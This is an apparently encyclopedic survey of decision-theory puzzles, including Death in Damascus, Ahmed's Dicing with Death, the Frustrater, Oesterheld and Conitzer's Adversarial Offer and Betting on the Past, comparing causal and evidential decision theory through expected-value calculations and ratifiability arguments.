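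In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* observes that the natural rule of choosing the best ratifiable option does not, strictly speaking, cover such a case. Harper's solution was to add the option of tossing a fair coin whose result Death cannot predict. If the man tosses it, he should think the book equally likely to name either city. Going straight to a city would then be no better than tossing the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable.

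Paul Weirich blocked this solution by changing the story so that if the man uses a random method, Death will know and look for him wherever he is. Armendt thinks this condition restricts the agent's options, but he also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. The lack of a ratifiable act will matter again in the case where the predictor sells boxes.

### A bookmaker's odds

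Suppose a bookmaker wants to trade tickets that pay $1 if the man stays in Damascus, at whatever price the man considers fair. Assume the stakes are too small to affect where he goes.

If he uses his initial credences unchanged, she can quote 80 cents for a ticket. This price is odd because CDT at that moment recommends leaving, and if he buys a ticket and then leaves, the ticket loses.

Under deliberational CDT, the chooser's price for a $1 bet that he will go to a particular city changes as he deliberates and settles at 50 cents. When he picks a city, it jumps to $1 or drops to zero. A bookmaker who can trade before and after his credence changes may be able to profit from the change, so bets on an agent's own act are a natural choice for constructing a Dutch book.

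If Levi and Spohn are right, the man has no fair price for a bet on his own choice, so an argument that begins with such a price could not be used against him. The bookmaker can announce her own odds, but they express her opinion of what he will do.

She might do better to bet on whether he survives. In the LessWrong entry *Death in Damascus*, the man chooses his city and decides at the same time whether to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if he lives. With a credence of 0.8 that the book says Damascus, he plans to go to Aleppo and values the ticket at $8.80, so he buys it. Once he has chosen, he realises that Death will be in Aleppo too and sells the worthless ticket back for a cent, losing 99 cents overall.

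Deliberating first does not protect him from the loss, because at equilibrium he still values the ticket at 0.5 × $11, or $5.50, whichever city he combines it with. But the offer must come before he settles on a city, since afterwards he would know the ticket was worthless. And if Death is reliable but not infallible, there is a small chance that the man lives and the ticket would pay, so the bookmaker must buy it back to guarantee her profit.

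### Dicing with Death

In Death in Damascus, an agent who follows EDT has no better way to escape than one who follows CDT. Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds a better way. For a small fee, a merchant offers the man a fair coin that will determine which city he goes to. Death can predict whether he will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

Let f be the fee, on a scale where the man's life is worth 1. Conditional on his choosing either city himself, he is almost certain to die, so EDT assigns each city a value of about 0. The coin gives him an even chance of survival wherever Death is, so its value is 0.5 − f. EDT therefore recommends the coin for any fee below about half the value of his life.

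Let q be his credence that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth q and staying is worth 1 − q. These values average 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, while the coin is worth 0.5 − f. At equilibrium, q is 0.5, so each city is worth 0.5.

Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, because paying is obviously the rational thing to do. His argument does not depend on how the man arrives at q. Under CDT, the man should reject the coin whether he uses his initial credence, revises it in deliberation or treats it as unknown, since no value of q makes the coin the best option.

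One reply is that he need not pay for a chance device if he can be one. On Harper's view, the equilibrium already has him choosing at random, and Lu adds that he could toss one of his own coins instead of giving it to the merchant. This reply succeeds only if Death cannot predict those free methods either. Schwarz, in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*, works out what follows if he can or cannot. The "tie-break" in this table is whatever settles the man's choice when deliberation has left him undecided. The averages are Schwarz's, rescaled so that survival is worth 1:

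| What Death can predict | Average under CDT | Average under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither coin nor tie-break | 0.5 | 0.5 − f |
| The coin only | 0.5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 0.5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the top two rows. Ahmed's objection depends on the third row, where Death can predict how the man will break a tie but not how a coin will land.

Schwarz argues that in this row CDT does not recommend being undecided. In Skyrms's model, an agent compares each option with the value of his present state of mind. If Death can foresee the tie-break, remaining undecided means certain death and is worth 0, while each city appears to be worth 0.5, so the man has reason to stop being undecided. But his deliberation has no equilibrium. If he settled on a city, the other would look better, and if he settled on the coin, going straight to a city would give him the same chance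 of survival without the fee.

Schwarz admits that this is awkward for CDT, but thinks it explains why paying seems so sensible. People assume that some option must be rational and see that neither city is, so they infer that paying must be. He suggests that a causalist could add a rule for such cases that ranks the unstable decisions by their value to someone who has made them. Tossing the coin would then rank first. This is Ahmed's verdict, but it would depend on a rule added to CDT, the theory he was attacking.

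Lu doubts that anyone could coherently believe the story. If Death predicts by finding patterns in the man's past behaviour, he has no relevant evidence, since meeting Death is unlike anything the man has done. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation will end in the same tie. Lu concedes that there could be other methods. A choice that feels arbitrary to the chooser may still have a cause that an observer could detect, such as a habit of picking the first option mentioned, so the third row may be possible.

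His other reply is that people's intuition in favour of the coin comes from a different situation, like taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots by watching the kicker's muscles. A gadget can randomise the direction of the kick at the last moment, but it leaves a small scar. Both theories recommend using it, because it deprives the goalkeeper of the information he needs. If the goalkeeper instead commits himself to one side when the kicker steps onto the pitch, and is still right 99% of the time, Lu thinks the gadget would achieve nothing except the scar. He thinks Death is like this second goalkeeper. An evidentialist will disagree, because the chance of scoring is still 1% conditional on kicking unaided and 50% conditional on using the gadget, so the example repeats the original disagreement.

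Lu accepts that followers of CDT would fare badly if the story were coherent and they could not randomise for free, but he compares them to people who have been dealt a bad hand. This defence is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have won the million by choosing differently, but the man who dies in Aleppo could have survived at no cost by staying in Damascus. Whatever theory they follow, everyone who meets Death has one safe city, so their opportunities do not explain why more of those who toss the coin survive.

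### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Wells published a related problem in 2019 that replaces the coin with a sum of money. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between the boxes according to what she expected:

| | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
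| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope. EDT also recommends this, because any box he takes is probably empty. CDT never recommends the envelope, for the same reason that it never recommends Ahmed's coin. The two boxes contain $100 between them in every column, so their causal expected values add up to $100, and at least one is worth $50 or more. Deliberation does not change this, since becoming more inclined to take the envelope only makes the boxes look better.

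Solomon thinks that the envelope attracts people because it is safe. He uses a theory by Lara Buchak in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Let the function be the square of the probability, and suppose that the agent has credence 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Then the value of either box is:

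0 + 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

This is less than $40, so a cautious causalist can take the envelope, but it doesn't follow that he always should. If he is sure that she predicted the envelope, he is sure that each box contains $50, and he has no reason to take $40 however cautious he is. Solomon says that anyone who recommends the envelope regardless of the agent's attitude to risk must appeal to the fact that people who take a box average less than $40. That average uses credences conditional on the act, which a causalist has already refused to use. Solomon also accepts that caution does not explain Ahmed's case, where the coin is itself a gamble.

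### If each side could choose its probabilities

In all these cases, EDT and CDT reach different verdicts from the same agent's opinions. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that the difference would vanish if each side could justify its probabilities however it liked. In the case where smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause, an evidentialist could declare that the right conditional credences are the ones that describe what smoking would bring about. The credence in cancer would then be the same given smoking as given not smoking, say 0.5, and EDT would recommend smoking, as CDT does.

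Vassend thinks that no evidentialist would accept this as a solution, because a major motive for EDT has been to keep causal assumptions out of decision theory. He concludes that there must be limits on how evidentialists may justify their conditional credences.

He also argues that, under a sensible limit, EDT cannot describe some ordinary choices. Suppose a system is working well, any interference would make a good result less likely, and leaving it alone would make no difference. Leaving it alone is clearly best. But the agent's overall credence in the good result is an average of his credences conditional on each act, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to perform that act. If some of these conditional credences are below the average, another must be above it, so leaving the system alone would have to count as evidence of a good result. CDT avoids the problem by separating the agent's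 opinion of the undisturbed system from his opinion of what each act would do. Levi and Spohn could resist this argument because it relies on credences about one's own acts.

In Dicing with Death, the same freedom would let an evidentialist agree with CDT and refuse the coin if he set his credence that Death is in Damascus at 0.5 conditional on either choice. But he would then be treating Death's highly reliable predictions as guesses. A causalist could not reach EDT's verdict by adjusting his pre-choice credence. Whatever that credence is, his chances of survival in the two cities average 0.5, so at least one city is as good as the coin. To make the coin the best option, he would have to change his mind about what his choice can affect.

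## The Adversarial Offer and its expected loss

In the Frustrater and in Dicing with Death, followers of CDT end up with less than they could have had, but nobody takes money from them. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt this kind of problem so that a seller can make a profit. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy neither, both boxes contain $3. Buyer and seller both think that her prediction has a 0.75 chance of being right, whatever he does. He cares only about money, values every dollar equally and has no coin or other device whose result she cannot predict. His gains and losses are these:

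| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### Two values for the same box

If he buys box 1, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, which has probability 0.25. The evidential expected value of buying it is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and the same is true of box 2. Since buying nothing costs him nothing, EDT recommends buying neither box, as do other theories that favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

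Under CDT, the buyer uses his credences before choosing. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, and box 2 contains money unless she predicted box 2, so their causal expected values are:

Box 1: (p₀ + p₂) × $3 − $1

Box 2: (p₀ + p₁) × $3 − $1

The three credences add up to 1, so the two sums in brackets add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, and the corresponding box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50. Declining is worth $0, so it never has the highest causal expected value.

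For example, suppose his credences are 0.4 that she predicted box 1, 0.4 that she predicted box 2 and 0.2 that she predicted neither. Each box then has a 0.6 chance of containing $3, and buying it has an expected gain of $0.80, so CDT permits him to buy either. These credences are consistent with her accuracy if he thinks he has a 44% chance of buying each box and a 12% chance of declining, and if her mistakes are split equally between the options he does not take. If he instead has credence 0.7 that she predicted box 1 and 0.3 that she predicted box 2, buying box 1 has an expected loss of $0.10 and buying box 2 an expected gain of $1.10, so he should buy box 2.

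### Whose expectation is it?

Several people could estimate what the buyer will gain from his purchase. Using the credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the follower of CDT, their estimates are:

| | Credence that the box he buys contains $3 | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Onlooker who knows how accurate she is | 0.25 | −$0.25 |
| EDT buyer considering the purchase | 0.25 | −$0.25 |
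| CDT buyer before choosing | 0.6 | +$0.80 |
| CDT buyer after paying | 0.25 | −$0.25 |

The seller can expect a profit without following EDT. She and the onlooker are not the ones buying, so CDT allows them to treat the purchase as evidence about the box. The CDT buyer would likewise value the box at 75 cents if someone else in his position had bought it, and he values his own box at 75 cents once he has paid.

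They all also agree on the average result of repeated play. If followers of CDT buy a thousand boxes, they will pay $1,000 and find about $750 inside. The CDT buyer accepts this forecast before he buys, but denies that it should guide his choice, because buying a box cannot take money out of it. Repeated losses would not change his mind, because they would confirm what he already believed, that the seller is right three times out of four. Whatever his credences the next time, he would again expect to gain at least 50 cents by buying one of the boxes.

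Anyone who cites the expected loss of 25 cents as a reason to decline therefore assumes that the buyer should use credences conditional on the act, as EDT requires. Causalists already refuse to do this in the smoking example and in Newcomb's problem. But here the buyer comes to regret his choice by CDT's own standard. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty still thinks he chose well, since taking it alone would have got him nothing. Once the buyer has paid, his credence that his box contains money is 0.25. Using that credence in the causal formula, he concludes that he would have done better to decline, and he could have foreseen this before he paid. A critic can point this out without assuming EDT, but she still has to explain why the credences he will have after choosing should matter when he chooses, which causalists themselves dispute.

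### Losing money and earning less

Oesterheld and Conitzer think voluntarily losing money is a more serious fault than earning less than someone else. A problem like Skalse's, which is built so that one theory's followers earn less than a rival theory's, need not make anyone lose money they could have kept by declining to take part.

The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem could say in his defense that he never had the chance of a million, but the buyer here could always have kept his dollar. A causalist can fairly point out that opportunities still differ, since a follower of EDT who declines usually leaves behind two full boxes, either of which would have brought him a profit of $2, while a follower of CDT usually faces one full box and one empty one. But the charge against the follower of CDT rests on comparing his result with the zero he could have had by declining, not with what a follower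 of EDT earns.

Someone who thinks that one-boxing is rational might still follow CDT in ordinary life, because hardly anyone will ever be offered Newcomb's boxes and the expected loss is negligible. The seller in the Adversarial Offer, however, makes an average of 25 cents on every sale, so she has a reason to look for followers of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the objection that such cases lie outside CDT's scope and so shouldn't be used to judge it. They reply that the offer resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages.

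Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a version with rock-paper-scissors. An opponent offers to pay a player $6 if he wins, but he must pay her $5 if he loses. He may refuse to play. He knows from experience that he wins 30% of their games, loses 40% and draws the rest. Suppose these rates hold whichever throw he uses. Playing then has an evidential expected value of 0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5, a loss of $0.20, so EDT recommends refusing.

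Let r, p and s be his credences that she will throw rock, paper and scissors this time. His throw cannot influence hers, so in dollars the causal expected values are:

Rock: 6s − 5p

Paper: 6r − 5s

Scissors: 6p − 5r

These add up to 6 − 5, or one dollar, because r, p and s add up to 1. At least one throw is therefore worth 33 cents or more, and CDT recommends playing.

This version needs no mysterious predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. At Christiano's stakes, an opponent profits if her wins outnumber her losses by more than 20%.

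### A buyer who tries to be unpredictable

The seller needs very little accuracy to profit from followers of CDT, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict them well enough to do so. A follower of CDT always buys one of the boxes, so the seller will be right half the time if she guesses which one at random. Suppose she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. If she puts m dollars in the box she expects him not to buy, the evidential expected value of his purchase is (1/2 − ε) × m − 1, which is negative when m is less than 2/(1 − 2ε). The causal expected value of the better box is at least m/2 − 1, which is positive when m is more than 2. If m is between those limits, he will buy a box and she will profit on average.

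At an accuracy of 55%, the seller profits on average only if she puts less than about $2.22 in a box. If she puts in $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but he loses an average of 5.5 cents. With the original $3, she profits on average only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. If she were infallible, he would lose his whole dollar on every purchase.

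A defender might respond that anyone so predictable is not really following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory because the buyer could be a deterministic computer program. If the seller has its source code, she can run a copy to predict its choice. It would be odd to conclude that no such program could follow CDT. However, the buyer must not be able to predict its own choice this way. If it knew that it would buy box 1, it would conclude that box 2 was probably full and buy that instead, contrary to what it knew.

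The buyer could also toss a coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller cannot predict how it will land, the buyer has at least an even chance of finding $3, so he makes an average profit of 50 cents or more. EDT would then require him to toss the coin, since buying a box outright is worth −$0.25 and declining is worth $0. CDT never requires the toss, because its causal expected value is the average of the values of the two boxes and can't exceed the higher one. CDT permits the toss when the boxes are tied, but it also permits the buyer to break ties by taking the alphabetically first box, and he will lose money if the seller knows this habit. Adding a cent to box 1 may also break the tie, and CDT would then forbid the toss.

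Suppose the buyer tosses a coin whenever he is indifferent. The seller might leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this scheme can fail, because a buyer who suspects it may think both boxes are empty, and CDT then recommends declining.

Instead, they suggest that she watch him and remove the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, which under CDT is a reason not to toss one. He will therefore choose without the coin, and she will profit as before. They see no reason to think that noticing he is choosing at random is less realistic than predicting his deliberate choice.

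If the seller cannot watch the buyer, she can again leave both boxes empty when she predicts that he will toss a coin. When she predicts that he won't, she can put in more money the more he suspects that the boxes are empty. If he is 80% sure that both are empty, at least one box must have at least a 10% chance of containing money, so more than $10 will tempt him. She still profits if the boxes that coin-tossers buy are empty often enough. A buyer who can randomise secretly and unpredictably is safe from all these schemes, but CDT does not tell him to be one.

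### No stable choice

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the wrong version of CDT in mind. They evaluate each option by the buyer's credences before he deliberates. Schwarz prefers a version in which an option must have the highest causal expected value at the moment of choice. No option passes this test, as the values below show for a seller whose wrong predictions are split equally among the options the buyer does not take.

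| If he expects to | Box 1 is worth | Box 2 is worth | Declining is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | about +$1.63 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | about +$1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | about +$1.63 | about +$1.63 | $0 |

No option is ratifiable, because whichever one the buyer expects to choose, another looks better. This includes declining, since a buyer who expects to decline should think that both boxes are probably full, which makes buying one look better.

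Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller cannot predict which box he will end up choosing, he makes an average profit of 50 cents, while followers of EDT who decline the offer get nothing. But this changes the original case, in which the seller's prediction is 75% accurate no matter how the buyer comes to choose.

If she can foresee how her deliberation will end, even remaining undecided is unstable. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying a box, but he would also understand the view that no option is then either permitted or forbidden. His version of CDT therefore recommends neither the losing purchase nor declining. To recommend declining, it would need a further rule like the one he suggested for Dicing with Death. That rule would rank declining first, since she expects $0 if she has decided to decline and −$0.25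 if she has decided to buy.

As in Death in Damascus, a coin that the seller cannot predict would restore a ratifiable option, which is to buy each box with probability 1/2. But the seller could remove this option by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Then, if he expects to toss the coin, he should expect empty boxes and prefer to decline, and if he expects to decline, he should prefer to buy.

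This depends on her responding to even the smallest amount of randomness. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study programs that learn by trial and error when the rewards depend partly on the probabilities with which the program acts. They call a problem *continuous* if a slight change in those probabilities can only slightly change the rewards and what happens next, and they prove that every continuous problem has a ratifiable policy, which may involve randomising. They also observe that a predictor may be unable to read exact probabilities from a program's code but can always estimate them by sampling its choices. A predictor who relies on sampling makes the problem continuous. Oesterheld, who also co-wrote the paper, concedes that a ratifiable option always exists against such a predictor.

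For example, suppose the seller simulates the buyer's choice twice, filling the boxes as usual if the results agree and leaving both empty if they differ. It is then ratifiable for the buyer to decline about 53% of the time and divide the remaining probability equally between the boxes. With those probabilities, each box has a one-third chance of containing $3, so its expected value equals its $1 price and the buyer breaks even on average.

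More generally, a ratifiable policy cannot have an expected loss when declining is free, because any act it uses must be at least as good as declining. This substantially weakens the expected-loss argument when buyers can randomise and the seller can only sample from their policies. Ratifiability does not help a buyer whose final choice the seller can predict, and Bell and colleagues show that a learning program may never settle on a ratifiable policy even when one exists.

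### Declining for fear of the worst

The proof that some box is worth at least 50 cents assumes that the buyer has exact credences about the seller's prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that causalists might drop this assumption. The buyer could instead use several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest causal expected value under any of them. Suppose he uses two distributions, one with a 0.7 probability that she predicted box 1 and 0.3 that she predicted box 2, and the other with these probabilities reversed. Each box's lowest expected value is then −$0.10, so he declines to buy. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing under every distribution, so its lowest expected value is also $1,000 higher and he takes both boxes.

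Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that the evidence in such cases does not support exact credences. He borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon in which someone knows that exactly three of the coloured balls in a box are blue, that one of those three has a red spot, and that an unknown number of the others have spots too. If she draws a ball, her credence that it has a red spot given that it is blue should be 1/3, but she has no basis for any exact unconditional credence that it has a red spot. Similarly, a predictor's record may support an exact credence that a box is empty given that one takes it, but no exact credence about which box is empty. Borchert's main target is the Frustrater, but he thinks his argument also covers the Adversarial Offer.

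If Borchert is right, a buyer with no exact credences cannot use the proof to rule out declining. He illustrates the mistake with three options. The first pays $10 for certain, the second pays $11 in one state and nothing in the other, and the third does the reverse. In each state, one of the other two options beats the first, but taking the $10 is sensible unless the buyer is very sure which state is true. Likewise, in the Adversarial Offer, some box beats declining under every exact credence, but neither box beats it under all of them.

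A buyer could try to work out exact credences from how likely he thinks he is to buy each box. Borchert objects that in the Frustrater, this would mean an agent reasons that he will probably take the red box and should therefore take the blue one. Borchert thinks nobody should treat the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against performing it. Joyce would answer that the agent's reason is his belief about where the money is. Borchert does not claim to have settled this disagreement, but he maintains that if someone adopts exact credences without enough evidence and loses money, those credences are at fault, not CDT.

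An agent without exact credences may still be forbidden to decline. Levi proposed that an option is permissible only if it is best under at least one of the agent's distributions, and declining is never best under any of them. The worst-case rule permits declining, but Borchert acknowledges that it can lead people to refuse free information. He mentions another rule that compares each option with the best one available under each distribution and minimises the largest shortfall. If the buyer considers every possible distribution, declining falls short by at most $2 and buying a box by as much as $3, so the buyer declines.

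How well the worst-case rule protects him depends on which distributions he considers. If they give each box a chance of between 0.4 and 0.6 of containing money, the lowest expected value of buying a box is 0.4 × $3 − $1 = +$0.20. He will buy one and lose an average of 25 cents, just as he would with exact credences. If the chances go as low as 0.3, he will refuse the original offer, but the seller can raise the payout to $3.90. The lowest expected value is then +$0.17, so he will buy, and she still makes an average of 2.5 cents per sale. To be safe against every payout that is profitable for the seller, he must consider, for each box, a distribution that gives it no more than a 0.25 chance of containing money. His credence that a box contained money would be 0.25 if he knew that he was going to buy it.

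The cautious version of CDT that Solomon uses for the Frustrater has a similar limitation. If the buyer has the credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and squares his probability of doing better than the worst outcome, he values each box at −$1 + 0.6² × $3 = $0.08, so he still buys one.

### Spencer's guarantee

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, also wants to do more than appeal to intuitions about the Frustrater, but he does not rely on an average loss. He begins with the principle that a rational agent prefers to face a decision that includes an option she knows will bring her a certain sum, rather than a decision in which every option would bring her the same smaller sum. His reason is that additional options never make a decision worse for someone who will choose rationally among them.

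He then describes two rooms. In the first, the agent receives $35. In the second, she faces the Frustrater, with its two boxes and $40 envelope. His principle implies that she should prefer the second room. But if she knows that she always follows CDT, she knows that she will take a box there and that it will probably be empty. Suppose she has credence 0.4 that the $100 is in box A, 0.4 that it is in box B, and 0.2 that each box contains $50. If she expects to choose the empty box 80% of the time when there is one, the second room is worth 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50, or $26, so CDT recommends the first room.

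Both arguments start from the fact that CDT never recommends the safe option. Oesterheld and Conitzer use credences conditional on the resulting purchase to count it as a loss. Spencer compares $35 with $40, two sums that the agent can have for certain, so he can say that she has gone wrong without using conditional credences, but he needs his principle to do so. To reject that principle, a causalist would have to say that a rational agent may need protection from a choice that she will later make rationally. Solomon replies that a sufficiently cautious follower of CDT expects to take the envelope and so enters the second room. He admits that causalists who consider such caution irrational cannot use this reply.

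Neither argument settles what to do in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but declining the offer is not a dominated option, and an agent who follows their own worst-case rule declines it and still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject even the principle that one should never choose a dominated option, but defend two-boxing on other grounds.

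Spencer notes that someone could exploit the agent in his example, since she settles for $35 when she could have had $40. He thinks perfectly rational agents can sometimes make a series of choices that is sure to lose them money, so he does not treat this as proof that she is irrational.

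## A bet on the past that is sure to lose

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses on average, and he is certain to lose only if the seller is infallible. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, describes a bet that a follower of CDT is certain to lose although nobody predicts anything. He later called it "Betting on the Past" in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Billy has written a proposition, P, on a slip of paper, and Suzie must choose between two bets on it. Bet 1 stakes $1 at odds of 10 to 1, and Bet 2 stakes $10 at odds of 1 to 10. Her gains and losses are these:

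| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. Suzie thinks she is free to take either bet, and she also believes in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including her choice. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses, so EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1. Ahmed thinks she should obviously take Bet 2.

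CDT uses her credence in P before she chooses, because she cannot influence the past. If that credence is p, the causal expected values in dollars are:

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so it dominates Bet 2. As Suzie becomes surer that she will take Bet 1, p falls towards 0 and the values of Bets 1 and 2 fall towards −$1 and −$10, respectively, but Bet 1 remains $9 better. Bet 1 is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and CDT recommends it throughout her deliberation, just as it recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

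### Whether she can influence P

In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz objects that P as worded here may be within Suzie's control. If the past caused her to take Bet 2, it follows that she takes Bet 2, and whether she takes it is up to her.

Ahmed's full version of the case avoids this difficulty. Suzie accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws that actually hold, determines that she lowers her hand. Whether P is true in an imagined situation depends only on what the world was like on that day.

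To show that CDT treats P as fixed, Ahmed uses Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. Suppose Suzie lowers her hand. To find out what would have happened if she had raised it, we imagine a world exactly like the actual one until shortly before her choice. Then a "small miracle" occurs, such as an extra neuron firing, and her hand goes up. The distant past is unchanged, so P is still true and she wins $10. On this account, she could have had $10 by taking Bet 1, but only if an actual law of nature had failed.

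Even with P clarified, Schwarz does not share Ahmed's judgment that Suzie should take Bet 2.

### Which outcomes count

The man who buys both rain tickets for $1.20 loses whether or not it rains. Bet 1 differs because it wins $10 if P is true. Anyone who calls it a sure loss has to ignore that outcome because Suzie is certain that P will be false if she takes the bet. By the same reasoning, she should ignore the $10 loss on Bet 2. That leaves a $1 loss on Bet 1 if P is false and a $1 gain on Bet 2 if P is true. These outcomes belong to different states, so she can no longer compare the two bets within a single state, as the dominance argument requires.

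This is an extreme case of the earlier disagreement about expected values. Suzie's credence in P is 0 conditional on Bet 1 and 1 conditional on Bet 2, so EDT gives no weight to the outcomes in which she takes Bet 1 and P is true, or takes Bet 2 and P is false. CDT weights them by p and 1 − p respectively. A causalist accepts that Suzie will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1, but adds that in that case Bet 2 would have lost her $10. Ahmed rejects this comparison because he thinks an agent should regard her options as worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures.

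His argument is stronger than one based on an average loss, because the buyer in the Adversarial Offer might be lucky and find $3 in his box. Suzie knows she can't be lucky, and it is hard to see why she should care about a prize she could win only if a law of nature failed. But causalists already count such outcomes if they recommend two-boxing when Newcomb's predictor is certain to be right.

Betting on the Past is a small Newcomb's problem with an entry fee. Suppose Suzie receives $11 if P is true and a further $9 if she raises her hand, and pays a $10 fee whatever she does. These sums produce the payoffs in Ahmed's table. Without the fee, a follower of CDT would win $9 and a follower of EDT $11. The follower of CDT loses money only because she must pay a fee larger than her winnings.

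If she could also refuse both bets, refusing would be ratifiable. Someone who expects to refuse thinks P is false, so she values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at −$10. Bet 1 would no longer be ratifiable, because refusing would be better. A causalist who acts on her initial credences would still take Bet 1 if her credence in P was above 1/11.

### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's companion case, an agent is confident that a deterministic theory, D, correctly describes the laws of nature. She must either raise her hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and she wins $1 if she is right. If her credence in D is 0.9 whichever she does, affirming D seems obviously better.

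CDT instead recommends denying D if it relies on Lewis's account. Suppose D is true. If she had answered differently, the distant past would have been the same, so an actual law would have had to fail, and D would have been false. So if she affirms D, denying it would have been correct, and if she denies D, affirming it would have been wrong. Assume also that if D is false, it would be false whatever she did. Then affirming would win the $1 only if D is true and she actually affirms it. Denying would win the $1 in that case too, and also if D is false. If she is as likely to affirm as to deny, affirming is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × $1, or 45 cents, and denying is worth 55 cents.

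Kment proves in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that this version of CDT never ranks affirming above denying. Denying has a 0.9 chance of being wrong, though it is not a sure loss. The causalist is in a weaker position here than in the bet on the past, because that probability is the agent's own credence in something she can't influence. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Ahmed therefore claims that CDT violates the principles that motivated it.

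The difficulty, as Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, is that the past and the laws are outside the agent's control but together settle what she will do, so she cannot hold both fixed while she considers different acts. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren blame the account of what would have happened if she had acted differently, not CDT itself. One of their remedies is to let her consider impossible worlds, in which she acts differently even though the past and the laws are unchanged. Kment points out that this remedy alone would leave CDT recommending Bet 1 in the bet on the past.

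### Laws as predictors

Elga (2022), in *Confession of a Causal Decision Theorist*, turns the difficulty into a dilemma by adding a Newcomb's problem with the same two acts. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was such that, given D, the agent raises her hand. She receives $1,000,000 if H is true, and another $1,000 if she does not raise her hand. Causalists say she should take the $1,000 because she cannot influence H.

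Elga proves that no single way of supposing an act can support both this choice and affirming D, provided that the agent never supposes something that D rules out. The main steps are as follows:

1. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D implies H, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. On the supposition that she does not raise it, D excludes H, so H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
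3. To prefer affirming D, she must find D more probable on the first supposition than its falsity is on the second.
4. H is then more probable on the first supposition than on the second. If the bonus for not raising her hand is small enough compared with the million, she should raise it.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers that an agent can start both problems with the same credences and finish with different ones. She treats the laws as an extremely accurate predictor whose forecast the agent does not know. The prizes on offer affect what the agent expects to do, and therefore what the agent thinks the laws predict.

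Fusco illustrates the idea with a woman in Hoboken who has a 0.75 credence that she will stay there. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go there. The causal expected value is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going, so under Skyrms's rules she becomes more confident of staying until she is certain of it. In a second problem, the predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if he expected her to stay, and she can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. CDT recommends going, and she becomes certain that she will go. Fusco thinks an agent could likewise affirm D in Elga's first problem and take the $1,000 in his second.

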